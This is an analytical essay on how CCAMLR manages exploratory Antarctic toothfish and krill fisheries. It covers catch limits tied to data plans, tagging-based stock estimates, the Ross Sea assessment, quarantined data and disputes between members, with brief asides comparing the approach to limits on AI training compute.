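Interest in toothfish grew quickly in the second half of the 1990s. These are large predatory fish that vessels catch on longlines, which carry thousands of baited hooks. The Commission adopted a general measure for new toothfish fisheries, Measure 112/XV, for the 1996/97 season instead of writing a full set of conditions for every proposal. It required vessels to spread their fishing over time and space, report data, limit their by-catch of other fish and carry international observers. Vessels also had to take steps to protect seabirds, because longlines catch albatrosses and petrels.

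Miller and colleagues list the changes that followed. In 1997 the Commission extended the measure to exploratory fisheries and added a Data Collection Plan. In 1999 it added a research plan and more detailed rules on by-catch. In 2000 it divided the fishing grounds into small-scale research units and required 20 research hauls, which are longline sets that crews make partly to gather data. In 2002 it defined the location of a haul more precisely.

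Research units and research hauls correct a bias in ordinary fishing. A captain free to choose will go back to the best spot, so the catch rates reveal little about the rest of the area. Under a single limit of 300 tonnes for a whole sea, boats could also take the entire catch from one underwater mountain and wipe out the fish there. If managers divide the area into ten units and allow 30 tonnes in each, they protect every local group of fish and get data from ten places. However, the crew has to spend fuel and days on poor ground. The idea came partly from the crab experiment and partly from an exploratory trawl fishery in the Indian Ocean sector.

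Crews in the toothfish fisheries also tag some of the fish they catch and release them alive. Tagging gives scientists an estimate of the stock's size that doesn't depend on a falling catch rate. If *M* tagged fish are alive in a stock of *N*, and vessels later catch *C* fish of which *R* carry tags, the tagged share of the catch should roughly match the tagged share of the stock. So *N* is about *MC*/*R*. For example, if 1,000 tagged fish are alive and a later catch of 10,000 fish includes 25 with tags, the stock is about 400,000 fish.

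The tagging method has weaknesses. If many tagged fish die after release, or if crews overlook tags, fewer tags come back and the stock looks larger than it is. If vessels return to the exact places where they released the fish, too many tags come back and the stock looks smaller than it is. Spreading the fishing over research units helps with this last problem, as long as vessels can reach the units each year.

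CCAMLR has kept adding rules of this kind. Vessels in exploratory fisheries may not fish for toothfish in water shallower than 550 metres. In four areas, though not in the Ross Sea, members must also submit a full research plan in the format CCAMLR uses for scientific proposals. Scientists normally review multi-year plans endorsed by the Commission every two years.

### Tying the catch to the information

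Two provisions of Measure 21-02 distinguish it most from an ordinary catch limit. The preamble states the general principle that exploratory fishing should not "expand faster than the acquisition of information" that the Commission needs to follow its convention. Paragraph 4 applies this principle by requiring the Commission to set a precautionary catch limit each year at a level "not substantially above" the catch needed to carry out the Data Collection Plan and evaluate the fishery.

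The principle in the preamble concerns the information needed to judge whether fishing meets the convention's requirements. Members must keep a fished population large enough to replace itself reliably, maintain its relationships with the species that depend on it, and avoid lasting changes to the ecosystem. A vessel could measure the length of every fish it catches for ten years without helping scientists judge any of this, and those measurements would then not justify a larger catch.

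In practice, if a member wants the catch limit raised from 300 to 600 tonnes, managers should ask what scientists have learned since the Commission set it at 300. If the plausible range for the stock is still 20,000 to 200,000 tonnes, doubling the limit would expand the fishery faster than knowledge of the stock has grown. If the range has narrowed to between 80,000 and 120,000 tonnes, the increase is easier to defend. Most cases will be less clear, because catch and knowledge have no common unit. The principle is part of a preamble and is worded with "should", so by itself it guides how members read the rule but does not bind them.

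Paragraph 4 is binding. It bases the catch limit on what scientists need to learn, whereas most fisheries rules base it on what the stock can sustain. If a stock could probably support a catch of 2,000 tonnes but the data plan needs only 300, the limit should be close to 300. Managers can therefore set a limit without a good estimate of the stock, which nobody has in a new fishery. The paragraph sets only a maximum, so the Commission can choose a lower limit if even the research catch might harm a small stock.

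How large a catch the plan needs is partly a matter of choice. Tagging gives a rough way to calculate it. The relative error of a tagging estimate is about 1/√*R*, where *R* is the number of tags that come back, so 25 returned tags give an error of about 20%. With 1,000 tagged fish alive in a stock of 400,000, the fleet must catch about 10,000 fish to get 25 tags back. If a fish weighs 30 kilograms on average, that is 300 tonnes. The result changes with the assumptions:

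| Tagged fish alive | Error that scientists accept | Catch needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 300 tonnes |
| 2,000 | 20% | 150 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,200 tonnes |

Halving the error requires four times the catch, while doubling the number of tagged fish halves the catch needed for a given error. The same sentence in Measure 21-02 could therefore support a limit of 150 tonnes or one of 1,200. It restrains the fishery only if the Scientific Committee states how precise an answer it needs and prefers methods that yield more information per fish. Otherwise, a member that wants a larger catch can ask for a more ambitious data plan. The measure also does not define "substantially", so a limit at twice the necessary level would be hard to challenge on the wording alone.

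The calculation requires an estimate of the stock's size, which tagging is supposed to provide. Scientists have to start with a guess and correct it as tags come back, which is possible because the Commission must set the limit every year. But setting it annually also lets any member withhold its consent each year, even when the science has not changed.

The catch also has to cover the cost of the voyage. If the data plan needs 150 tonnes and six vessels apply, each would get 25 tonnes, which may not pay for the fuel. The measure does not list profitability among the reasons for a higher limit, but the word "substantially" may give the Commission some room to allow for it.

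The formula in paragraph 4 applies only to exploratory fisheries. In the first season, when a fishery is still new and scientists know least, Measure 21-01 merely lets the Commission take whatever action it considers necessary. The Commission can set a low limit, as it did for the crabs, but the measure sets no ceiling.

Basing limits on what scientists need to learn would suit AI training in one respect, because nobody can yet estimate a safe amount of training compute the way a biologist estimates a sustainable catch. Regulators would still need a study plan precise enough that they could calculate from it how large a training run has to be.

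### When a fishery stops being exploratory

Under Measure 21-02, a fishery stays exploratory until CCAMLR has enough information to evaluate the distribution, abundance and demography of the target species and so estimate the potential yield. CCAMLR must also have enough information to review the possible effects on dependent and related species, such as seals that eat the target fish or other fish that share its food. Finally, the Scientific Committee must have enough information to advise the Commission on suitable catches and, where appropriate, on fishing effort and gear.

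These conditions are broader than the test in Article 6(6), which covers only the fished stocks. In the Antarctic, a good estimate of the target stock is not enough if nobody can judge how fishing affects its predators. As under Article 6(6), the assessment does not have to be favourable.

The wording is nevertheless loose. It does not specify how precise the estimate of yield must be. The condition on other species requires only that CCAMLR can review the effects, so a short review with an inconclusive result might satisfy it. There is also no deadline or formal procedure for changing a fishery's status. A government can always ask for better data if it wants a fishery to stay exploratory, or say that the data are sufficient if it wants the fishery released. In 1998 the Scientific Committee saw a need to define more clearly when a fishery is no longer exploratory.

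In 2000 CCAMLR responded by trying to make the stages matter less. Miller and colleagues describe a Unified Regulatory Framework that extended advance notice and research and data plans to fisheries at every stage. The secretariat would keep a Fishery Plan for each fishery, setting out its rules, recent fishing activity and available data in one document. Scientists could use it to see whether a new assessment was possible or needed. When all fisheries have similar reporting duties, it matters less exactly when one stops being exploratory.

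The framework made the threshold less important without defining it, and CCAMLR kept the categories. Members must now give notice by 1 June for krill fishing in the main krill areas too, while krill fishing anywhere else falls under Measure 21-02. But the special catch limit in paragraph 4 still applies only to exploratory fisheries, so a fishery's status still affects how much vessels may catch.

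The 2023/24 schedule has measures for seven exploratory toothfish fisheries, the same number of exploratory fisheries that Caddell counted in 2016. The Commission renewed all seven measures in October 2025, although it allowed no directed toothfish fishing in at least one of the areas. One of the seven is the Ross Sea, where vessels have fished since the 1990s and scientists have far more data than in most of the others. Because the "exploratory" label covers both this well-studied fishery and an area with no directed fishing, an outsider can learn little from it about how much scientists know.

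### Fisheries that members notified but never fished

CCAMLR's designers expected small catches to produce data that would lead to assessments, but in many cases nobody made those catches. Sabourenkov and Miller found in 2004, as Miller and colleagues report, that vessels had fished only a relatively small number of the many new and exploratory fisheries that CCAMLR had authorised. They counted a fishery as unfished if it had no reported catch or a reported catch of less than one tonne.

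Members probably gave notice of fisheries they then did not use because a notification kept an option open at little cost. A company also might not know by June whether its vessel would be free in December, how much ice there would be or what price toothfish would fetch. But the secretariat had to process papers and scientists had to give advice for each notification, even if no vessel sailed.

Miller and colleagues argue that the lack of fishing eroded precaution, because uncertainty about the stock kept growing while the notifications continued. Suppose that scientists recommend a limit of 300 tonnes based on a comparison with a similar ground. Five years later, nobody has fished or surveyed the area, so the advice still rests on the same comparison. Meanwhile, illegal vessels may have fished there, or the scientists may have changed their view of the similar ground. If a vessel finally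 arrives, it can take 300 tonnes under advice that looks established but has never been tested against data from the area.

In 2001 the Scientific Committee agreed on what it called a prospecting default arrangement. Its advice on an unfished fishery would stand for several years, with a note that no surveys or fishing supported it. The Commission agreed that the scientists should give no further advice until they had new information. This saved much work but left the original guess in place. Under a stricter arrangement, the old limit would have lapsed after a few years or fallen each year, so that a company could not count on keeping its option to fish indefinitely.

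The penalty for missing data does not help here, because it concerns the last season in which vessels fished. A member that never fishes owes no data and can notify again the next year. The notification fee gives members a better reason to be selective. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 21-02 (2017) Exploratory fisheries* (2017), the Commission decided how much of each payment was refundable. Since 2019, a member gets the whole fee back if the Commission's own decision stops the fishery, and otherwise gets nothing back, even if its vessel stays in port.

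## Ross Sea toothfish: a fishery exploratory since the 1990s

A longline fishery for Antarctic toothfish (*Dissostichus mawsoni*) began in the Ross Sea, off Antarctica south of New Zealand, in the 1996/97 season with one vessel, which caught nothing. In 2023/24, 23 vessels caught 3,287 tonnes under a limit of 3,499 tonnes. Scientists have assessed the stock since 2005, and their latest estimate puts it well above the target. The fishery's history shows how the exploratory rule can lead to a full assessment, though CCAMLR still classes the fishery as exploratory.

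Antarctic toothfish grow slowly, taking about ten years to reach a metre. Females on the continental slope start to spawn at around age 17, and the oldest fish on record was 48. The young live mostly on the shallower shelf in the south. As they grow they move down the slope, and many later travel to ridges and seamounts in the north, where they spawn in winter. Vessels mostly set their lines 800 to 1,800 metres deep. A stock like this would take decades to rebuild after heavy fishing, much as marbled rockcod has.

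### Early limits far above the catch

CCAMLR publishes the limits and catches for every season, and names each season after the year in which it ends. The catches below include a little Patagonian toothfish, a related species that counts towards the same limit:

| Season | Vessels | Limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 1,980 | 0 | 0% |
| 1998 | 1 | 1,510 | 42 | 3% |
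| 1999 | 2 | 2,281 | 297 | 13% |
| 2000 | 3 | 2,090 | 752 | 36% |
| 2001 | 7 | 2,064 | 623 | 30% |
| 2002 | 2 | 2,508 | 1,367 | 55% |
| 2003 | 9 | 3,760 | 1,795 | 48% |
| 2004 | 21 | 3,250 | 2,190 | 67% |
| 2005 | 10 | 3,250 | 3,217 | 99% |
| 2024 | 23 | 3,499 | 3,288 | 94% |

The limits did not restrain the fishery in its early years. From 1997 to 2001, vessels caught 17% of the tonnage that CCAMLR allowed. Sea ice, distance and the small number of interested companies probably did far more to keep catches down. (A cap on training compute set far above the largest run anyone plans would be just as idle.)

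Measure 21-02 now ties an exploratory fishery's limit to the catch needed for its Data Collection Plan. The 1998 limit of 1,510 tonnes seems larger than any such plan would have required, and the only vessel fishing that year caught 42 tonnes. In 2003 the Commission raised the limit by half, although vessels had caught little more than half of the previous limit and the first stock assessment was still two years away.

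The dates don't support the defence that scientists needed a large catch to estimate the stock by tagging. According to *Stock Annex for the 2024 assessment of Ross Sea region Antarctic toothfish* (Dunn and Devine, 2024), New Zealand vessels started tagging in 2001, mainly to find out where the fish go, and concentrated on small fish that seemed more likely to survive. Estimating abundance became an aim only in 2004. From 2005, crews had to match the sizes of tagged fish to the sizes in the catch, and the assessment ignores all tags released before then.

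A rough calculation shows what a tagging plan would have needed if it had started in the first season. Crews now tag at least one fish for every tonne they catch. When they catch more, they release more tagged fish and check more fish for tags, so recaptures grow with the square of the catch. Suppose the stock weighs 78,000 tonnes, close to the current estimate of the spawning stock before fishing began. If vessels catch 500 tonnes a season and tag 500 fish, the next season's catch is 0.64% of the stock and should contain about three of those tags.

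About 32 tags would come back over five seasons if no tagged fish died and crews noticed every tag. With the death and detection rates scientists now use, it would take about seven seasons to get 25 tags back, enough for an error of around 20%. A catch of 2,000 tonnes a season would return almost that many in two seasons.

So a limit near 2,000 tonnes could be justified as a way to get a quick answer, but only alongside a tagging programme. Scientists could have got the same answer at less risk with a quarter of that tonnage, though it would have taken longer. The Ross Sea had the high limit without the tagging programme.

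The high limits seem to have done no harm. Scientists now estimate that the 1997 limit was about 2.5% of the unfished spawning stock. But nobody knew that in 1997, and if the spawning stock had been 8,000 tonnes, the limit would have let vessels take a quarter of it in one season. The limits started to matter in 2005, when the fleet first came close to reaching one. The first stock assessment, made that year, allowed scientists to calculate the limits.

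### From tagged fish to a stock estimate

By the end of the 2024 season, crews had tagged and released 74,375 Antarctic toothfish in the Ross Sea region and caught 4,701 of them again. The simple tagging ratio, *MC*/*R*, tends to overestimate the stock when few tags come back, and it gives no answer at all when none do. The Chapman estimator corrects for this by adding one to each count:

*N* = (*M* + 1)(*C* + 1)/(*R* + 1) − 1

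As before, *M* is the number of tagged fish alive, *C* the later catch and *R* the number of tags in it. Suppose 1,000 tagged fish are alive and vessels catch 500 fish, five of them tagged. The estimate is 1,001 × 501 / 6 − 1, or about 83,600 fish. The simple ratio would give 100,000.

Five tags are too few for a reliable answer, because chance alone can easily change the count:

| Tags found among 500 fish | Estimated stock (fish) |
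|---|---|
| 2 | 167,000 |
| 5 | 83,600 |
| 8 | 55,700 |

If the stock held 100,000 fish, a catch of 500 would contain five tags on average, but in about one season in four it would contain two or fewer, or eight or more. The estimate could then triple or fall by two-thirds from one season to the next while the stock stayed the same. A catch of 5,000 would contain about 50 tags. Similar luck might make that 42 or 58, giving estimates of 116,000 or 85,000 fish.

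Vessels in the Ross Sea recaptured 131 tagged Antarctic toothfish in 2012 and 397 in 2024, so chance alone causes an error of roughly 5% to 9% in a single season's stock estimate for the whole region. Other errors now matter more. Some tagged fish die from the handling, and some crews miss tags. Analysts estimate each vessel's survival and detection rates by comparing it with others that fished in the same place and season. Dunn and Devine put the fleet's average survival rate for tagged fish at 75% and its detection rate at 69%. Together these losses roughly halve the number of tags returned, so an analyst who ignored them would estimate the stock at almost twice its true size.

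Tags also come back only if vessels return to where they released fish. From 2006 to 2016, CCAMLR closed several small research units as part of an experiment that kept fishing concentrated in the central Ross Sea. This partly reversed the earlier policy of spreading vessels out to learn about the whole area. After 2017, a new marine protected area pushed more of the fleet onto the slope, and recaptures rose above their ten-year average in 2021 and 2022. Some of that increase may reflect vessels fishing again where they had released tagged fish, which makes a stock look smaller than it is.

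Scientists cannot rely on catch rates to track the stock. Catch rates rose for several years, then fell and levelled off, but Dunn and Devine attribute much of this pattern to ice, changes in boundaries and crews getting better at finding fish, so they leave catch rates out of the assessment.

For a small stock, managers can turn a Chapman estimate directly into a catch limit. For Antarctic toothfish near the South Sandwich Islands, scientists averaged five years of estimates to get 846 tonnes, applied a harvest rate of 3.8% and recommended a limit of 32 tonnes, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (2025).

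The Ross Sea assessment uses a more elaborate model that tracks the number of males and females at each age from 1 to 50. It starts in 1995 with a trial value for the unfished stock. For each year it adds young fish, removes the catch and natural deaths, and makes the survivors a year older. It applies the same steps separately to the fish that crews tagged each year, and predicts how many of their tags should turn up in each later season, as well as the ages of the fish in the catch. The analysts then adjust the trial values until the predictions match the records as closely as possible. A fish tagged in 2010 and caught in 2016 still adds information, and one unlucky season has little effect on the result.

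A separate survey of young fish on the southern shelf, begun in 2012, shows how many will enter the fishery. Its catch limit is 64 tonnes for 2025/26 and 85 tonnes for 2026/27. CCAMLR's scientists reviewed the survey design and agreed that the catch suited the research, so the survey follows the principle of Measure 21-02 much more closely than the commercial fishery does.

*Assessment models for Antarctic toothfish (Dissostichus mawsoni) in the Ross Sea region* (Dunn and Devine, 2024) estimates that the spawning stock weighed 77,920 tonnes before fishing (95% interval 72,060 to 84,690) and 50,860 tonnes in 2024, or 65.2% of the unfished level. Earlier assessments had wider margins of error, but the estimates have not drifted up or down as data accumulated. The result also changed little when the analysts gave more or less weight to the tag, age or survey data.

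The true uncertainty is probably larger than that interval. In a preliminary trial, Dunn and Devine replaced the individual tag records with Chapman estimates for separate parts of the region. The estimate of the unfished spawning stock rose to 128,480 tonnes, with an interval of 96,370 to 206,730 tonnes. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one is too narrow or is centred too high or too low. If the trial is nearer the truth, the official estimate is too low, which is the cautious direction. In 2025 the working group said that tag-based assessments like this one probably understate the uncertainty about how many fish there are.

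Some of the model's other inputs are assumptions. Analysts set the natural death rate at 0.13 a year, but estimates from earlier versions of the model ranged from 0.09 to 0.13. A lower rate could mean that the stock supports a smaller catch, because fish that die more slowly are also replaced more slowly. The analysts also used a value from studies of other species for the stock's ability to keep producing young when adults are scarce.

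### The rule that turns the estimate into a limit

CCAMLR's decision rule for toothfish looks 35 years ahead. Analysts run the model forward many times, with the same tonnage caught every year and different numbers of young fish. They look for the largest annual catch that meets both of these conditions at the end of the period:

- The spawning stock has at least an even chance of being at or above 50% of its unfished level.
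- The chance that it is below 20% of that level is no more than 10%.

The target, 50% of the unfished level, is high for a commercial fishery. Dunn and Devine calculate that the Ross Sea stock would give its largest long-term catch at about 24%. The rule therefore allows a smaller long-term catch but leaves about twice as many spawning fish. The stock is now at about 65%, so meeting the target still means reducing it.

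In 2024 the 50% condition determined the limit, and the chance of ending below 20% was under 1%. Dunn and Devine recommended roughly 3,300 tonnes a year for 2024/25 and 2025/26, assuming that young fish would keep arriving as they had over the latest ten years with data. The limit would have been 3,123 tonnes if they had used the latest twelve years, and 3,460 tonnes if they had used every available year. The choice of years affected the limit more than most of the technical changes they tested.

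A constant catch becomes more dangerous as a stock shrinks. A catch of 3,300 tonnes is about 6.5% of the present spawning stock, but it would be 8.5% of the stock at its target and 16.5% if the stock fell to 20,000 tonnes. These shares are rough because vessels also catch fish that have not yet spawned. A harvest-rate rule fixes the share, so at 6.5% the limit for a stock of 20,000 tonnes would be 1,300 tonnes. CCAMLR's scientists redo the assessment every two years, so managers would not keep the same catch for 35 years while the stock collapsed. However, the projection assumes that recent conditions will continue for decades, which is doubtful in a warming ocean.

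CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2025) records the Committee's view that the constant-catch rule, with its 35-year projection, is no longer best practice. The members agreed to work on rules based on harvest rates, starting from the current rule's objectives, and to test them on simulated stocks first. Dunn and Devine found that a rate-based rule would currently allow a higher catch, because the stock is still above its target. The benefit would come later, since the limit would fall automatically if the stock did.

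### Untrusted catches and a four-day season

CCAMLR has quarantined catch data from seven Ross Sea seasons, 2011 and 2013 to 2018, because it has no confidence in the amounts or locations that certain vessels reported. The quarantined catches total about 1,800 tonnes. CCAMLR lists 700 tonnes in quarantine for 2014, the most of any season, alongside 2,221 tonnes of other Antarctic toothfish. It lists none for 2019 to 2024.

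The quarantine also covers those vessels' tagging, by-catch and observer records. Dunn and Devine still count the quarantined tonnage as fish removed from the stock, but they leave out the tags and lengths. These vessels therefore used up part of the catch limit and contributed almost nothing to the assessment, which is close to the worst outcome for an exploratory fishery. CCAMLR requires two scientific observers on every vessel in the fishery, but this evidently does not guarantee usable records. The penalty in Measure 21-02 doesn't help much either, because it applies to missing data but not to incorrect data.

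Illegal fishing is a smaller gap in the records. CCAMLR estimated 632 tonnes of illegal catch in the region between 1997 and 2011, and the assessment includes it.

The other failure came in the 2024/25 season, in the part of the fishery north of 70° S. This area gets 19% of the overall catch limit, the grounds further south get 66%, and a research zone inside the protected area gets 15%. The northern area closed four days after the season opened, but vessels had already exceeded its limit by 54%. With an overall limit of about 3,300 tonnes, the northern share would be around 630 tonnes and the excess around 340 tonnes.

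Vessels in the Ross Sea fish against a shared limit, so each crew gains by catching its fish before the others do. The secretariat has to forecast when the fleet will reach the limit and close the area in time. If 20 vessels each catch 12 tonnes a day, they reach a 630-tonne limit in less than three days, and closing one day late puts the catch 38% over. Some vessels had arrived up to 46 days before the opening. CCAMLR requires vessels to leave an area when it closes but has no rule against waiting there before it opens. The working group thought the early arrivals might have contributed to the overrun, along with very high catch rates and the size of the fleet.

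The total catch stayed within the overall limit because the secretariat took the northern excess into account in deciding when to close the southern grounds. That protects the stock as a whole, but the northern area has the oldest fish, and scientists have found evidence of spawning there. Moving 340 tonnes of catch from the south to the north therefore matters, even if the total stays the same.

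The rush may also have damaged the data. CCAMLR reports that tag recapture rates in the north fell that season while catch rates rose. Vessels had moved further east and crews had little time to handle fish carefully, so these changes could be mistaken for evidence of more fish. The working group asked for an investigation of the catches and tags from the vessels involved. It warned that overruns would become more likely, and the data worse, if members notified more vessels for the fishery. Members had notified 27 vessels for 2024/25, compared with the 23 that fished the season before.

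CCAMLR could prevent much of this by giving each vessel its own share of the northern limit, so nobody would gain by hurrying. It could also limit the number of vessels, one form of the effort limit in Article 6(6).

### The dispute over precaution

Ecologists have questioned whether CCAMLR manages the Ross Sea as cautiously as it claims. Abrams (2014) argued in *How precautionary is the policy governing the Ross Sea Antarctic toothfish* that too little was known about the species' life history and place in the food web to call the planned reduction of the spawning stock precautionary. Toothfish are large predators, and seals and killer whales eat them. A model that follows only toothfish can't show how halving the spawning stock affects these other animals and the toothfish's prey.

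Hanchet, Sainsbury and colleagues (2015), scientists involved in CCAMLR's work, replied in *CCAMLR's precautionary approach to management focusing on Ross Sea toothfish fishery*. They defended the management as precautionary, citing its conservative target and the regular assessments that let managers adjust the catch while the stock is still large.

Later evidence about the toothfish themselves mostly favours the reply. After 27 years of fishing, the estimated spawning stock is still nearly two-thirds of its unfished level. A panel of independent experts reviewed the assessment in 2018 and judged it suitable for precautionary management. The analysts have also made some cautious choices where they lacked data. For example, they leave out the deaths of fish caught on lost lines. Vessels lost 3% to 8% of their hooks to ice and gear failures between 2008 and 2011, and the lost lines may have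 killed another 175 to 244 tonnes of fish a year. Tests showed that including these deaths would raise the estimate of the original stock, and could make the current stock look healthier too.

Researchers have also learned more about the species' life. Winter surveys have found evidence of spawning in the north, probably between mid-July and the end of August. But CCAMLR's 2024 summary of possible climate effects still lists changes in deaths from predators and in where the fish spawn as "Not known".

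The ecologists' point about the food web remains open. The research plan that CCAMLR's scientists updated in 2022 includes top predators and the ecosystem effects of fishing. Researchers also track the number of larger toothfish in two areas that matter to toothfish-eating mammals, visiting each every other year. This work may detect a local shortage of prey, but the decision rule contains no term for seals or whales, and the 50% target is not based on a measurement of how much they need.

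The protected area that took effect in December 2017 closes much of the shelf to commercial fishing, covers important feeding grounds for predators that breed on land, and gives scientists an unfished area to compare with the fished one. It will expire after 35 years unless members renew it. Some of the fishery's direct effects on other animals are already small. Vessels have reported only one dead seabird in the fishery's history.

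Abrams's criticism is therefore strongest where the exploratory rule is also strictest. A member could reasonably argue that the Ross Sea fishery has met Measure 21-02's condition on yield but not yet its condition on dependent and related species.

### No agreed route out of exploratory status

However, the Commission has not given this as its reason for keeping the label. A simpler explanation is that there was "not yet an agreed mechanism" for moving a fishery from one category to another, as the Scientific Committee noted in October 2025. Some members had proposed a new framework for toothfish fisheries, but members had not agreed on it.

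The Committee made this remark about Subarea 88.3, further east along the Antarctic coast, during efforts to bring it into the exploratory category. Members have fished there for research for many years. They finished the research plan that the Commission discussed in 2017 and then another three-year plan, and they are working towards a stock assessment. CCAMLR records two obstacles to making the area exploratory. The first is that Measure 21-02 turns new fisheries into exploratory ones, and the Committee read "new" as applying only where nobody had fished before. On this reading, the research that should have prepared the area for exploratory fishing has helped to disqualify it. The second is another measure, which bans directed toothfish fishing in the area until scientists have surveyed the stock and the Commission decides to open it. The Committee asked the Commission for guidance.

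The Ross Sea fishery has no clear procedure for ending its exploratory status. Measure 21-02 does not specify who should propose the change, which body should certify that the information is sufficient, or which rules would then apply.

Nobody has much reason to press for an answer. Fishing companies would gain little tonnage if the fishery lost its exploratory label, because the Commission already sets the Ross Sea limit with the decision rule it uses for assessed toothfish stocks. The 3,499-tonne limit for 2024 reflects what scientists think the stock can support, and has no visible connection to the minimum catch a Data Collection Plan would need. In this respect, the Ross Sea is already treated as an established fishery. Scientists benefit from the data requirements that come with the label, above all compulsory tagging, because the stock estimate would gradually become unreliable without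 new tags.

But CCAMLR could keep those duties without the label. Vessels already tag toothfish in non-exploratory fisheries, and the Commission could write the same obligations into the measure that governs the Ross Sea. It would have to agree by consensus on what counts as sufficient information, and members could then apply the same test to every other exploratory fishery.

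## East Antarctic toothfish and krill: what happens when members disagree

CCAMLR decides by consensus, so a measure passes only if no member objects. When a member objects, the outcome depends on the legal default, which applies until members agree on something else. In Division 58.4.1, off East Antarctica, members can't agree on a research plan, and CCAMLR has allowed no exploratory toothfish fishing since 2018/19. In the much larger krill fishery near the Antarctic Peninsula, members did not renew a measure that spread the catch between areas, so it lapsed at the end of the 2023/24 season and vessels kept fishing without it.

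### Mixed gear in Division 58.4.1

Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain share one research plan for Antarctic toothfish in two neighbouring divisions. The plan is going ahead in Division 58.4.2, where CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 41-05 (2025)* lets two Australian and two French vessels fish with longlines in 2025/26. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 41-11 (2025)* bans directed fishing for the species in Division 58.4.1 that season.

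The dispute is about fishing gear. The plan for Division 58.4.1 uses more than one design of longline. In Division 58.4.2, both countries that fished in 2024/25 used autolines, on which a machine baits the hooks. This probably explains why the same objection has not stopped fishing there.

Dr S. Kasatkina, a Russian scientist on the Scientific Committee, argues that all research vessels should use the same gear. According to CCAMLR, she cited papers in which different gear gave different results for abundance, population structure and tag returns. She noted that multi-vessel surveys in the north-east Atlantic use standard gear, and that Korea and Ukraine use the same type of gear for their toothfish research in Subarea 88.3.

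She also cited the tagging results. Between 2005 and 2018, crews released 11,235 tagged toothfish and recaptured 57 of them, or 0.5%. In the Ross Sea, crews have recaptured about 6%, though a fleet that catches a larger share of the stock will find more tags.

A low return rate could mean that the stock is large compared with the catch, or that one type of gear injures many fish, which then die before any vessel can recapture them. An analyst who missed those deaths would overestimate the stock. Kasatkina's concern is reasonable, because a catch limit based on that overestimate might not be safe.

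All the other members recommended going ahead. They replied that the return rate was not unusually low, that it was consistent with separate estimates from catch rates and seabed area, and that tagging practice had improved since 2018. They also argued that the plan would test the objection directly, because the five countries had added an experiment to compare the gears, as a working group recommended in 2024.

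The experiment would calibrate the gears by finding a scaling factor between them. Suppose two vessels using different gears fish the same ground at the same time, and one catches 30 fish per thousand hooks while the other catches 20. Analysts can then divide the first vessel's catch rates by 1.5 to compare them with the second's. Similarly, if crews tag and release equal numbers of fish from each gear in the same place, and twice as many tags come back from one group, fish from the other gear probably survive less well.

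The tag comparison could take a long time. At a return rate of 0.5%, crews would have to release about 5,000 fish from each gear to get 25 tags back for each. In total, that is almost as many fish as they tagged between 2005 and 2018. Returns would rise if vessels fished the release sites more heavily. Standardizing the gear would avoid this work, but some vessels would have to change their equipment, and scientists would still not know whether mixed gear had distorted the older data.

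The other members have the better scientific case, because their plan would produce evidence on the point in dispute. They also noted that CCAMLR does not prohibit mixed gear in any of its other fisheries or in other research with several vessels. In the Ross Sea, analysts already estimate tag survival and detection separately for each vessel.

Members disagree partly about what a slash means in CCAMLR's format for research plans. The format calls for "calibration/standardisation of sampling gear", and in October 2025 the Scientific Committee asked the Commission what this meant. According to CCAMLR's record, the secretariat confirmed that the slash was intended to mean "or". Russia maintained that a plan has to include both, while many members thought a plan could use whichever suited its design. The Commission did not settle the question.

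Russia added that the fishery should now count as new, since nobody had fished in the division for more than two seasons. Many members disagreed, and the wording of Measure 21-01 supports them because seasons without fishing don't count in its test. Under Russia's reading, a member could block a fishery for a few years and then argue that the gap had returned it to the first stage. CCAMLR also dropped the words "exploratory fishery" from the title of Measure 41-11 in 2024/25, according to the history in its *Conservation Measure 41-11 (2024)*.

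While the division stays closed, crews release no new tags and recover no old ones, so neither side can find out whether gear explains the low returns. The fish already tagged are also dying. At the natural death rate that analysts use for the Ross Sea, 0.13 a year, about 60% of those alive in 2018 would have died by 2025. If fishing resumes, scientists will largely have to restart their tagging work.

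The closure protects the stock, which would matter if the stock is small. But the burden falls on the five countries behind the plan and CCAMLR's scientists. Russia is not one of the five, so its fleet gives up no catch under the plan when Russia objects.

### Research fishing with nowhere to go

By contrast, members have years of research data from Subarea 88.3, but because of that research the area no longer counts as "new", so it can't become an exploratory fishery.

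Research fishing is not one of the stages in CCAMLR's sequence. The UK Government lists five types of fishery that CCAMLR recognises: new, exploratory, established, closed and lapsed. The ban on directed toothfish fishing in Subarea 88.3 exempts research, but only for small catches. In one research block, for example, each vessel may set seven lines, and the catch limit is 20 tonnes.

In October 2025 the Commission agreed that the rules provide no way to turn a research fishery into an exploratory one. It asked the Scientific Committee to work out what information such a change should require and to propose a procedure. A short amendment could let the Commission reclassify an area once members have completed a research plan there and the Committee has reviewed the results.

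The amendment would need consensus, though. The area also overlaps with a marine protected area that Argentina and Chile have proposed around the Antarctic Peninsula. The Committee has asked how to reconcile the two proposals, so a dispute over the protected area could delay the fishery too. Until members agree on the amendment, a larger fishery cannot begin, and the research can continue only with their approval.

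There are good reasons to leave some areas closed, even if that means knowing less about the fish. Chile wanted to do research fishing in an area west of South Georgia that has had a catch limit of zero for 18 years. Dr Montenegro, a scientist who supported the plan, argued that only data from fishing there could show whether the proposed catch was appropriate. The British scientist Dr Collins replied that a marginal improvement in the stock assessment did not justify opening the area. The Scientific Committee noted the benefits of an undisturbed seabed and recommended that anyone proposing research fishing in a closed area provide a very strong justification.

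Montenegro's argument would apply to any unfished area, so by itself it can't justify opening a particular one. The case for research in Division 58.4.1 is more specific, because CCAMLR has already classed the fishery as exploratory and scientists there have a defined question to answer.

### The lapse of the krill measure

Krill are small, shrimp-like crustaceans that form huge swarms and feed many of the Southern Ocean's penguins, seals and whales. Fishing companies sell them mainly as meal and oil for fish farms. Nearly all the catch comes from Area 48 in the south-west Atlantic, which includes the Antarctic Peninsula (Subarea 48.1), the South Orkney Islands (48.2), South Georgia (48.3) and the South Sandwich Islands (48.4).

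Measure 51-01 sets a catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes for Area 48, but vessels must stop at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes until members agree how to divide the larger limit among smaller areas. Members set the trigger in 1991 by adding up each subarea's highest catch to date, so it does not depend on how much krill there is. According to The Fish Site (2026), a fish-farming news service, the trigger is less than 1% of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill that a 2019 survey estimated.

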